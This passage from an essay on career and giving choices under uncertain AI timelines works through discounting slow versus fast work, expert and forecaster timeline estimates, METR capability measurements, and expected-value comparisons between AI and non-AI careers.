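Vaintrob and West mention an even cruder model, which they call very simplistic, where benefits that take more than ten years to arrive count for nothing. This gives the career that starts now ten effective years, almost the same as the 10 per cent discount, but gives the career with ten years of training zero instead of 3.3. The value of slow work is therefore much more sensitive to how the chance of transformation changes over time.

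That chance probably changes over time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord breaks down Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The forecast implies a 28 per cent chance that such AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after, and 24 per cent after that. If it hasn't arrived by early 2029, the chance for the next four years is 35 out of 72, or about 49 per cent. If it still hasn't arrived by early 2033, the chance for the following four years falls to 13 out of 37, or about 35 per cent.

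On those odds, a medical student who qualifies in early 2033 has only a 37 per cent chance of starting work before the transformation. But students who do start work before it can expect a longer career than the earlier risk implies, because the delay would suggest that AGI is harder to build than Kokotajlo thought.

People are also unsure what the risk is, and this uncertainty affects a career's expected value. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2 or 18 per cent. The career with training is worth 18.6 effective years at 2 per cent and 0.8 at 18 per cent, so its expected value is the average of these, 9.7. This is nearly three times the earlier figure of 3.3, so putting the average chance of 10 per cent into the formula gives the wrong answer. The career that starts now gains proportionally less, rising from 9.9 to 16.6.

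*GiveWell misuses discount rates* raises the same objection to calculations by GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. The remedy is to calculate a project's value at each plausible rate and average the results. *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates* also lowers its recommended rate for this reason, but only by a tenth of a percentage point. The correction is far larger if AI might transform everything within a few years.

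The calculation also gives no value to benefits that would come after the transformation, though some effects, such as a saved child's life, may outlast it. The relevant risk to the child's later years is catastrophe, which is only part of the total risk.

Transformation might also take years to reach the people a career serves. If the chance of it starting in the richest countries was still 10 per cent a year, but it reached Malawi five years later, a nurse starting work in Malawi now could expect 14.7 effective years instead of 9.9. The career with ten years of training would be worth 5.7 instead of 3.3.

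### Fast and slow work in the same field

Two programmes that treat the same children can take very different amounts of time to produce benefits. A reader of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* pointed out that the bed nets many donors fund last only about three years, so AI should hardly affect anyone's willingness to buy them. If a net gives equal protection in each of three years, a 10 per cent yearly discount leaves 90 per cent of its value. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, an employee of the Against Malaria Foundation reported that timelines made no difference to their daily work of making net distributions more efficient and transparent.

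The benefits of deworming pills come much more slowly. Part of the case for the pills is that treated children may earn more as adults. According to *GiveWell’s updated estimate of deworming and decay*, GiveWell assumes that this benefit begins about eight years after treatment and lasts for 40 years. If the extra income is the same every year, discounting it at 10 per cent a year leaves only about 11 per cent of its value. GiveWell has usually used a rate of 4 per cent, much of which reflects that extra money matters less as people get richer. Only 1.4 percentage points cover the chance that a major event prevents the benefits. Raising the total rate to 7 per cent would cut the value of deworming by about 45 per cent.

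Transformation threatens the later decades of a 40-year career distributing nets as much as those of any other career. But it would waste at most the nets distributed in the last few years before it, whereas a deworming specialist might have spent 15 years on treatments whose main benefits were still to come.

Work for farmed animals also varies in how quickly it could help. Hazo's *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* compares the main kinds. An American beef cow is 18 to 22 months old at slaughter, so persuading people to eat less beef may not reduce the number of cows for about that long. Farms that adopt slower-growing chickens first need new breeding flocks, and building up several generations could take years. A reader who works on corporate campaigns replied that breeders have already done much of this, and that further growth might now take a year or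 two. A machine that stuns animals before slaughter can start to reduce suffering as soon as someone installs it.

The best-documented estimates are for cage-free egg pledges. In *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, Saulius Šimčikas estimated how long pledges won by an animal charity would matter. He put the chance of something making them irrelevant, such as human extinction or cultivated meat replacing farms, at 1.5 per cent a year until 2049 and 2.5 per cent a year for the following century. On those figures, a pledge has an even chance of still being relevant after 37 years. Vaintrob and West adjusted the estimate to allow for AI, which cut the 37 years to nine. They consider their version oversimplified and do not strongly endorse it, but feel fairly strongly that advocates should apply some discount of this kind.

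The pledges lose less than three quarters of their value. Šimčikas also had to consider when hens would have left their cages without the campaign, and his rough middle guess for the deadline of a European ban was about 2055. If a pledge therefore makes a difference for 30 years, it is worth about 24 effective years at his rates. A constant yearly chance of 7.4 per cent, which also gives a median of nine years, reduces this to about 12. The value falls by only half because most of the years that AI removes from the curve come after the ban, when the pledge would have made no difference.

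A delay before the pledge takes effect could reduce its value further. A typical Polish company pledged in 2018 with a 2025 deadline. If campaigners won a pledge today with the same seven-year wait, and it then made a difference for 30 years, it would be worth only about seven effective years.

Ord worked out the discount for a possible new book. After publishing *The Precipice*, he thought there was no time to write another, because a book needs about five years to have a real impact. He later decided he had given up on the idea too quickly. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so if the whole benefit arrived in year five, a new book would keep 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. If readers instead benefited equally over the ten years from then, and the yearly risk stayed the same, it would keep about 66 per cent.

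### Dividing effort between fast and slow work

Most people who give money away support some quick projects and some slow ones. The author of *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* had earlier built a mathematical model of how a funder should divide its spending. Fast projects, such as pain relief, help only in the year when the funder pays for them. Slow projects, such as better schooling or animal welfare laws, add to a stock of benefits B that gradually wears off:

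dB/dt = cxᵅ − λB

Here x is yearly spending on slow projects, c is how much that spending achieves, α captures diminishing returns, and λ is the rate at which the benefits fade. The model adds the fast and slow benefits at each moment, multiplies the sum by the probability that AGI has not arrived, and finds the spending plan with the highest total. Unspent money earns interest. The funder also has some chance of getting a year's warning of AGI, in which case it spends all its remaining money on fast projects.

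In one example, fast projects do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run, before any discount for AGI. Money grows by 5 per cent a year, other risks reduce future benefits by 3 per cent a year, and the chance of a warning is 50 per cent. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75 per cent chance by 2061, the best plan already includes some spending on fast projects, partly because the best slow ones soon have all the money they need. Bringing those dates forward to 2030 and 2040 shifts more spending to fast projects. The model is sensitive to its inputs and is meant as an illustration rather than a guide to decisions.

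A simplified version shows why slow projects stay in the plan. If a fast project gives five units of benefit at once, a slow one might give one unit in the first year and 5 per cent less each year after that, for a total of 20. A 10 per cent yearly chance of AGI reduces that total to about 6.9, which is still more than five. The fast project is better only if the chance is above about 16 per cent a year.

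People choosing careers have more reason than donors to start useful work early, because work is harder to speed up than spending. A funder with a year's warning can spend its remaining money on pain relief, but a nurse cannot fit 30 years of care into 12 months.

At least one large funder is already spending faster partly because of AI. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-off surge, seven months after the organisation committed $175 million for the year. It did so mainly because it expected much more money for global health in future, from its own backers and from others. A secondary reason was that a far richer world may need less aid if the AI transition goes safely. We can infer little from the decision about how large an obsolescence discount the organisation would apply to any given project.

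Mousa, a programme officer who works on global health priorities, wrote in June 2026 that funders in the field had historically assumed the future would be relatively similar to the past. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, thinks this is still largely true of funders outside AI. His advice goes beyond choosing faster projects. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, for example, regulatory approval could become the main obstacle, and slow work on food law might then be worth more.

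### How much better slow work has to be

A slow project can make up for its lower chance of arriving in time by doing more good if it does arrive. Suppose that a quick project would be worth Q and has probability p of paying off before the transformation, while a slow one would be worth S and has probability q. The slow one has the higher expected value if qS is greater than pQ, which means

S/Q > p/q.

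The slow project must be worth more than the quick one by a factor equal to the quick project's chance of paying off in time divided by the slow project's chance. If the yearly risk is constant, this factor depends only on how much later the slow project pays off. At 10 per cent a year, a project that takes five years longer must be worth 1.7 times as much, ten years longer 2.9 times as much, and 20 years longer 8.2 times as much.

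One option is commonly two or three times better than another, and Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, especially if it can keep growing. In 2009, he and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He was writing about work to make the AI transition go well, but the same arithmetic applies to a new vaccine or a campaign for animals.

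In 2026, an animal advocate who had earlier favoured quick projects because of AI argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the case for them was weaker than it seemed. The advocate thought few people would put the chance of the world staying much the same for ten years below 10 per cent, so a ten-year project would still be the better choice if it were worth more than five times as much as a quick one. By the break-even rule, this is correct only if the quick project has about a 50 per cent chance of paying off in time, since 50 divided by 10 is five. If the quick project were almost certain to succeed, the slow one would have to be worth nearly ten times as much.

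The advocate's figure makes sense for some quick projects. If the chance of no transformation over ten years is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is constant, the chance of none over three years is about 50 per cent. But for a stunning machine that starts work within a year, the chance of no transformation before then is about 79 per cent, and the slow project would need to be worth about eight times as much to match it.

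The same post doubts that AI decides most of these choices. A plan to help wild animals in 15 years may need steady funding, a stable government and officials who still care about the environment, and any of these could fail first. Some quick projects, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, might look about as good as the slow ones even without AI. The advocate also suspects that many people dislike backing projects that will probably achieve nothing, even when the expected value is high. That dislike may be stronger when choosing a career, because a person has only one working life and can't spread it over 20 long shots as a donor can with money. It is a reason to prefer quick work regardless of how soon AI will arrive.

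Another common shortcut is to treat the expected date of transformation as if it were certain. In a discussion of Hazo's post, West compared saving five animals a year for ten years with saving four a year indefinitely. If farming ends in exactly ten years, the totals are 50 and 40. If it ends in exactly 20 years, they are 50 and 80. If farming instead has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, it still lasts ten years on average, but the short project saves about 33 animals in expectation and the indefinite one saves 40. The indefinite project does better because farming might last for several decades, and the short project stops after ten years. The short project becomes better only if the annual chance is above about 15 per cent.

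Students face a similar choice between starting work and continuing to train. *Planning 80,000 hours at the plausible end of the world* compares starting technical AI research now with staying in education, for someone who thinks short and medium timelines are equally likely. Starting now might achieve five units of good on short timelines and two on medium ones, or 3.5 on average. Staying in education achieves roughly nothing on short timelines, so it has to achieve more than seven on medium ones to be better. A student deciding between a job at a vaccination charity and a doctorate in immunology could do the same calculation.

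The student can also change course later, which makes the doctorate less risky. Leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, so if the forecast dates for AGI move closer, a second-year student can still take the job at the charity. But if the first clear sign is the arrival of AGI itself, it will be too late to switch. A student who starts work first can still apply for a doctorate if the forecast dates move further away.

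## How much probability each future deserves

The chance that a non-AI career will still matter depends on when AI becomes capable enough to transform society, how quickly society then changes, and whether the outcome is good or bad. Forecasts often fail to separate these questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly distinguishes between the time until AI has a particular ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until people can no longer change the outcome.

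For work whose benefits arrive in a given year, the probability that transformation comes first is

P(transformation first) = P(capable AI in time) × P(society transforms in time, given capable AI)

If someone puts these at 80 and 50 per cent, transformation has a 40 per cent chance of coming first. Even if transformation were certain to be catastrophic, the work would keep 60 per cent of its expected value. How transformation turns out matters only in the other 40 per cent of cases, where it determines whether the work is worthless, unnecessary or still useful.

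### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. These four groups made much the same forecasts in the first three rounds. The institute compared them in pairs and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

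The institute first reported that experts gave slow AI progress by 2030 a 28 per cent chance and rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. Critics noticed that it had actually asked each expert to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

A predicted share of votes can differ from a probability. Suppose one expert is sure that AI will end up between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that a quarter of the panel will call this rapid. She answers 25 per cent. Another expert sees a one in four chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. He also answers 25 per cent, because that is the average share of votes he expects, but only his answer is also the probability of such fast progress.

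One of the institute's researchers defended the format, arguing that a later vote makes it possible to reward accurate forecasts on a question with no objective answer. But the institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23 per cent as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how likely a stall or a rapid transformation is.

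The panel's forecasts for AGI are more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can outperform even a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 per cent chance, and expected it in 2047 if it happened.

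Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't come this century, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of it by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. AGI therefore becomes as likely as not only after 2050. On those odds, a student who qualifies as a doctor in 2033 would probably work for more than 20 years before AGI arrives.

The same survey asked about AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would rank with electricity, as a technology of the century. They gave 24 per cent to a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and 11 per cent to something comparable to the rise of humans. That leaves about 65 per cent for a change no bigger than electricity, which transformed hospitals without replacing doctors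 and nurses.

Experts gave a 35 per cent chance of changes on the scale of agriculture or greater by 2040, but only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may be statistical, because a few people with dramatic expectations can raise an average without moving a median. The rest may reflect the chance that AI becomes transformative without being AGI.

The panel's evidence about outcomes is much vaguer. About 58 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Someone could expect a positive effect on the United States and still think malaria would persist in Malawi or that farms would keep more chickens in cages.

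### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong, and many of these well-informed people are very unsure of their own forecasts.

Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His own median for its arrival is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred. So he sees about a one in ten chance that it arrives within three years, and the same chance that it takes more than a century.

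Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts is broad too. The most likely year was 2028, but he put the chance of such AI by then at only 27 per cent. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord worries that people who hear "four years" will take it to mean three to five.

Disagreement supports a broad forecast only if the people who disagree are about equally likely to be right. A forecaster with a much better record should get more weight. But a student who can't tell which of two forecasters to trust can average their forecasts. If one gives AGI a 70 per cent chance by 2035 and the other gives 20 per cent, the average is 45 per cent, and she should take both early and late dates seriously.

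### The shorter forecasts of 2026

Ord wrote before several forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, forecast when AI will become so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and explained that they assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

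A much larger change followed in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, had given the superhuman researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

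METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, and outsiders can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Under the forecasters' own model, acceleration as large as they inferred from the report had less than a 4 per cent chance. The model may have underestimated the pace of progress, or the estimate of the acceleration may be too high. But Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several other trends, and most of these pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some relied on what AI companies' employees said about their own productivity, which may be too optimistic.

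Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under a 50 per cent chance. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028.

The November forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone thinks AI that can automate all white-collar work has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows it down, but also sees a 30 per cent chance that governments or companies will delay it past that date. Their overall probability that it arrives before 2028 falls to 35 per cent.

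Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assesses two conclusions that people drew from the METR report. Davidson sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

The second depends on the strength of the feedback loop between AI and AI research. The loop could weaken if researchers ran short of computing power for their experiments. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the view that this shortage would prevent any large acceleration, but the shortage could still slow progress later. AI that automated AI research in 2027 and then improved gradually might leave a malaria researcher many more useful years than AI that became superintelligent in 2028.

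The main forecasts differ in what they predict as well as when:

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| Ord, for Forethought | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | 50% by 2038 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% by 2030 |
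| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work, without a slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

### Measurements of what AI can do

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the longest would grow tenfold to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

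Some of the growth in AI time horizons was easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Lengthening the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours. This casts more doubt on early growth than on recent growth, because above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time the length of a task doubles.

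*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested whether errors in the human task times could explain the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if horizons double every 3.6 months, that would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

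The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on tasks closer to ordinary paid work. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models.

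These results count against a stall in the next year or two. If current methods were reaching their limits, we would expect time horizons to double more slowly and scores on new kinds of work to level off. Neither has happened. The results can't rule out a stall in 2029, because a trend can continue up to a limit nobody has noticed.

It is harder to infer how quickly society will change. If a client gave 100 of the index's freelance projects to the best agent, about 59 of the results would be worse than a professional's, and someone would have to identify them. The index also leaves out most of what a nurse does, and a hospital can't simply reject a bad result and ask for another.

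AI also does better where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems by rewarding right answers, but they can't do the same for a question like which disease a ministry should tackle first.

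*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of AI's horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. A ratio of 33 is only about five doublings, so if it stayed the same and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, AI at work would be about 18 months behind the benchmarks. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. If that continued, the delay would keep getting longer, but four months of data from one company are too little to show whether it will.

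### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 per cent almost as soon as the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In September 2025, the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

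The programming result is less dramatic than it seems. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent meant five correct answers, and earlier models had already solved three between them. But something similar happened with METR's time horizons. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts did not expect an even chance of reaching eight hours until 2030. If this horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would have passed eight hours by about October 2026.

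People who work on AI forecasting full time have made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra thought the forecast already looked much too conservative. It may have been more accurate than it seemed in March, because METR's November figure was 27 hours, although METR had added harder tasks by then.

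The AI Futures Project made the opposite error. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. At that pace, events that take three years in the scenario would take four.

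The record therefore supports moving the panel's dates for AI's abilities earlier, perhaps by several years, and treating the fastest scenarios as somewhat too fast. We can't work out an exact correction from a handful of benchmarks, since AI often improves fastest on tests with clear answers. We have even less reason to apply the same correction to forecasts about society. Economists who expected modest growth despite rapid AI progress were predicting what companies and governments would do with AI, and nobody has yet been able to score those predictions.

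### Two illustrative sets of probabilities

The five futures overlap, so adding up their probabilities can count the same world twice. A world where AI eliminates malaria in 2055 is one of abundance, but also one where transformation comes after much malaria work has already helped people. We can avoid double counting by sorting worlds by their state in the year a project's benefits arrive. The 2055 world then counts only as late transformation for a project whose benefits arrive in 2040, and as abundance for one whose benefits arrive in 2060.

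The numbers below are invented for two hypothetical readers considering a project whose benefits would all arrive in 2040. For simplicity, we assume that society can be transformed by 2040 only if sufficiently capable AI arrives by 2035.

| Question | Expects fast change | Expects slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Will capable AI arrive by 2035? | 90% | 40% |
| If so, will it have transformed society by 2040? | 80% | 25% |
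| Chance of a transformed society by 2040 | 72% | 10% |

The first reader broadly agrees with the AI Futures Project. The second starts from the panel's 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, but moves to 40 per cent by 2035 because panels have often expected progress to come later than it did. This reader also shares many economists' doubts about how quickly society would respond.

They also disagree about what a transformation would bring. The first reader gives a 25 per cent chance to catastrophe, 50 per cent to the problem being solved and 25 per cent to it persisting. The second gives these outcomes 10, 40 and 50 per cent. The last column of the next table shows the project's value in each case, assuming it would be worth 100 units in an undisturbed world. If transformation hasn't come by 2070, the project is worth slightly less than 100, because a crash or war that held AI back might have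 damaged the project too.

| State of the world | Expects fast change | Expects slow change | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040, AI has caused extinction or taken control | 18% | 1% | 0 |
| By 2040, well-aligned AI has solved the problem | 36% | 4% | 5 |
| By 2040, AI has transformed the world but the problem persists | 18% | 5% | 50 |
| Transformation comes between 2040 and 2070 | 20% | 40% | 100 |
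| AI stalls, is held back or changes society too slowly to transform it by 2070 | 8% | 50% | 90 |

The project is worth 38 units to the reader who expects fast change and about 88 to the one who expects slow change. To see which disagreement matters most, we can give the first reader one of the second reader's answers at a time, while keeping the relative chances of the two late cases the same:

| Answer changed | Expected value |
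|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| How likely the different outcomes are | 47 |
| When capable AI arrives | 71 |
| How quickly society changes | 79 |

The speed of social change affects the total most, and the evidence about it is the weakest. The date of capable AI affects the total almost as much. Starting from the second reader's numbers and making the changes in reverse gives the same order.

Disagreement about whether AI will be catastrophic or wonderful hardly affects the total. If the first reader halved the probability of catastrophe to 9 per cent and moved the difference to abundance, the project would gain less than half a unit, since it achieves very little in either case. The total depends more on how much work abundance would leave for the project. If AI had invented a cure by 2040 but patients still needed the project's clinics to receive it, the project might be worth 40 units in that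 future instead of 5, and the first reader's total would rise to about 51.

A project's finish date can matter as much as any of these forecasts. If the first reader sees a 20 per cent chance of a transformed society by 2029, with the same mix of outcomes, a project that would do as much good but finish in 2029 would be worth about 82 units. That is nearly as much as the slower project is worth to someone who expects slow change.

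## Whether to plan only for the futures where your work counts

In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, explained why he still makes long-term plans, although he expected AI to bring serious changes within two to five years. He thought that most futures with extremely capable AI were either very good or very bad. If everyone ends up rich or dead, it will hardly matter how well he saved, invested or prepared his children. His personal decisions make the most difference if AI matters less, perhaps about as much as the internet, so he mostly plans for that. For instance, he looked at historical returns and electricity prices before buying more solar panels, and he books dance gigs a year or more ahead.

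The same reasoning seems to apply to people with non-AI careers. Suppose a climate scientist's work will matter only if AI neither ruins the world nor solves its problems. Perhaps she should plan as if that future were certain.

But Kaufman made an exception for his own job, which could matter a great deal in a world with very capable AI, whereas his solar panels probably could not. AI makes it easier to design dangerous pathogens, so he wanted a comprehensive detection system in place quickly. He also expected AI to speed up the computing more than the building of partnerships, and planned around that.

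### When it is safe to ignore a future

*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells a story that the statistician Jim Savage used in 1954 to describe the logic behind this kind of planning. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He realizes that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. So he should buy without knowing who will win. According to the sure-thing principle, someone who would prefer one option to another whether or not an event happens should prefer it without knowing whether the event will happen.

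A closely related rule covers ties. If two options would turn out equally well in some futures, a person can ignore those futures when choosing between them. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in a paper also called *The Sure-Thing Principle*, explain that Savage used the principle only informally, to motivate a formal assumption of this kind. Let p be the probability of a muddled future. If options A and B are worth a₁ and b₁ in that future, and a₂ and b₂ in all others, then

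value of A − value of B = p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₂ − b₂)

If a₂ equals b₂, the last term is zero, so A is better whenever a₁ is greater than b₁, even if the muddled future has a probability of only 1 per cent.

Kaufman's dance gigs fit this rule well. If AI has killed everyone by 2028 or made everyone rich, it will hardly matter whether he accepted a booking for that year. So he can decide as if life will go on as usual, without needing to know how likely that is.

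A choice between two non-AI careers can work the same way. A graduate choosing between research on lung disease and work to improve schools might think that neither would achieve anything lasting in catastrophe or abundance. She should then pick whichever would do more good in a muddled future, and a new forecast that halves the probability of that future gives her no reason to switch. However, this works only if both careers would produce their benefits at about the same time. If schools would improve from next year but a lung treatment would reach patients only in 2040, the work on schools would do some good even if AI transformed the world in 2035, so the two careers would not be equally valuable in that future.

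Some of Kaufman's own decisions also fail this test. He had become a little more willing to put up with problems in his wrists and other joints rather than have treatment that would hurt in the short term but help in the long term. If medicine is about to improve enormously, the treatment would cause the same pain for only a few years of benefit, so waiting would be better. He also wondered whether the solar panels had been a mistake, because keeping the money invested would have left him freer to respond to change.

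Saving for retirement raises the same difficulty, because people could spend the money or give it away now. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement* (2025), David Denkenberger suggests that people multiply what they would otherwise save by the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year and puts that probability at 60 per cent would save $6,000. Denkenberger recommends donating much of the rest while it can still make a difference.

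Kaufman's reasoning would leave the full $10,000 unchanged however unlikely an ordinary retirement became. Denkenberger's rule seems better for someone who would give the money away, because a bed net bought in 2027 protects a child that year whatever AI does in 2035. The rule is approximate, and Denkenberger's early calculations suggested saving somewhat more than it implies. A career is also much harder to scale than a pension contribution, because completing 60 per cent of a medical degree doesn't qualify someone to work as a doctor.

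### Reasons to prepare for a normal life

In 2023, Mowshowitz gave much the same practical advice as Kaufman, even though he thought AGI would very probably wipe out everything of value if it came reasonably soon. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he told readers to save nearly as much as they otherwise would, to have children if they wanted them, and to avoid large debts other than a mortgage. A normal future could still happen, and someone who borrows money due in 2033 has to be able to repay it if the world is still there. He recalled that nuclear planners at RAND didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money.

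Most of his reasons, though, are about how people feel and behave in the meantime. He thinks living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty. People who haven't prepared for a normal future worry about it, and their lack of preparation also matters to their loved ones and colleagues. They may find it hard to admit they were wrong about AI, because by then the consequences of admitting it seem too serious.

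These harms come before any transformation, so they count in every future. If a medical student drops out in 2027 and runs up debts because she expects the world to end in 2032, she may have five miserable years even if she is right. So Mowshowitz's argument depends less than Kaufman's on ignoring the extreme futures. But it does little to settle which career is best, since a job in AI safety can also provide an income and colleagues. Like Kaufman, Mowshowitz makes an exception for work that bears on the danger. He says the risk of nuclear war should not radically change what people do unless their actions are relevant to that risk.

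### Two careers with different strengths

When someone is choosing between a non-AI career and a career in AI, the options are usually not tied in the extreme futures. The AI career may do most of its good in exactly the futures where the non-AI career does none. Suppose two careers have these values:

| Career | Value in a muddled future | Value in all other futures |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI career | 10 | 0 |
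| AI career | 4 | 8 |

In a muddled future, the non-AI career does 10 units of good and the AI career does 4, so a person who plans only for that future will choose the non-AI career. But if that future has a 40 per cent chance, the non-AI career has an expected value of 0.4 × 10, or 4 units, and the AI career has an expected value of (0.4 × 4) + (0.6 × 8), or 6.4. By ignoring the other 60 per cent of the probability, the person gives up more than a third of the good they could expect to do.

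The careers are equally good when

10p = 4p + 8(1 − p)

which gives p = 8/14, or about 57 per cent. The non-AI career is the better choice only if the muddled future is more likely than that. This makes sense because the AI career's lead in the other futures, 8 units, is bigger than the non-AI career's lead of 6 in the muddled one.

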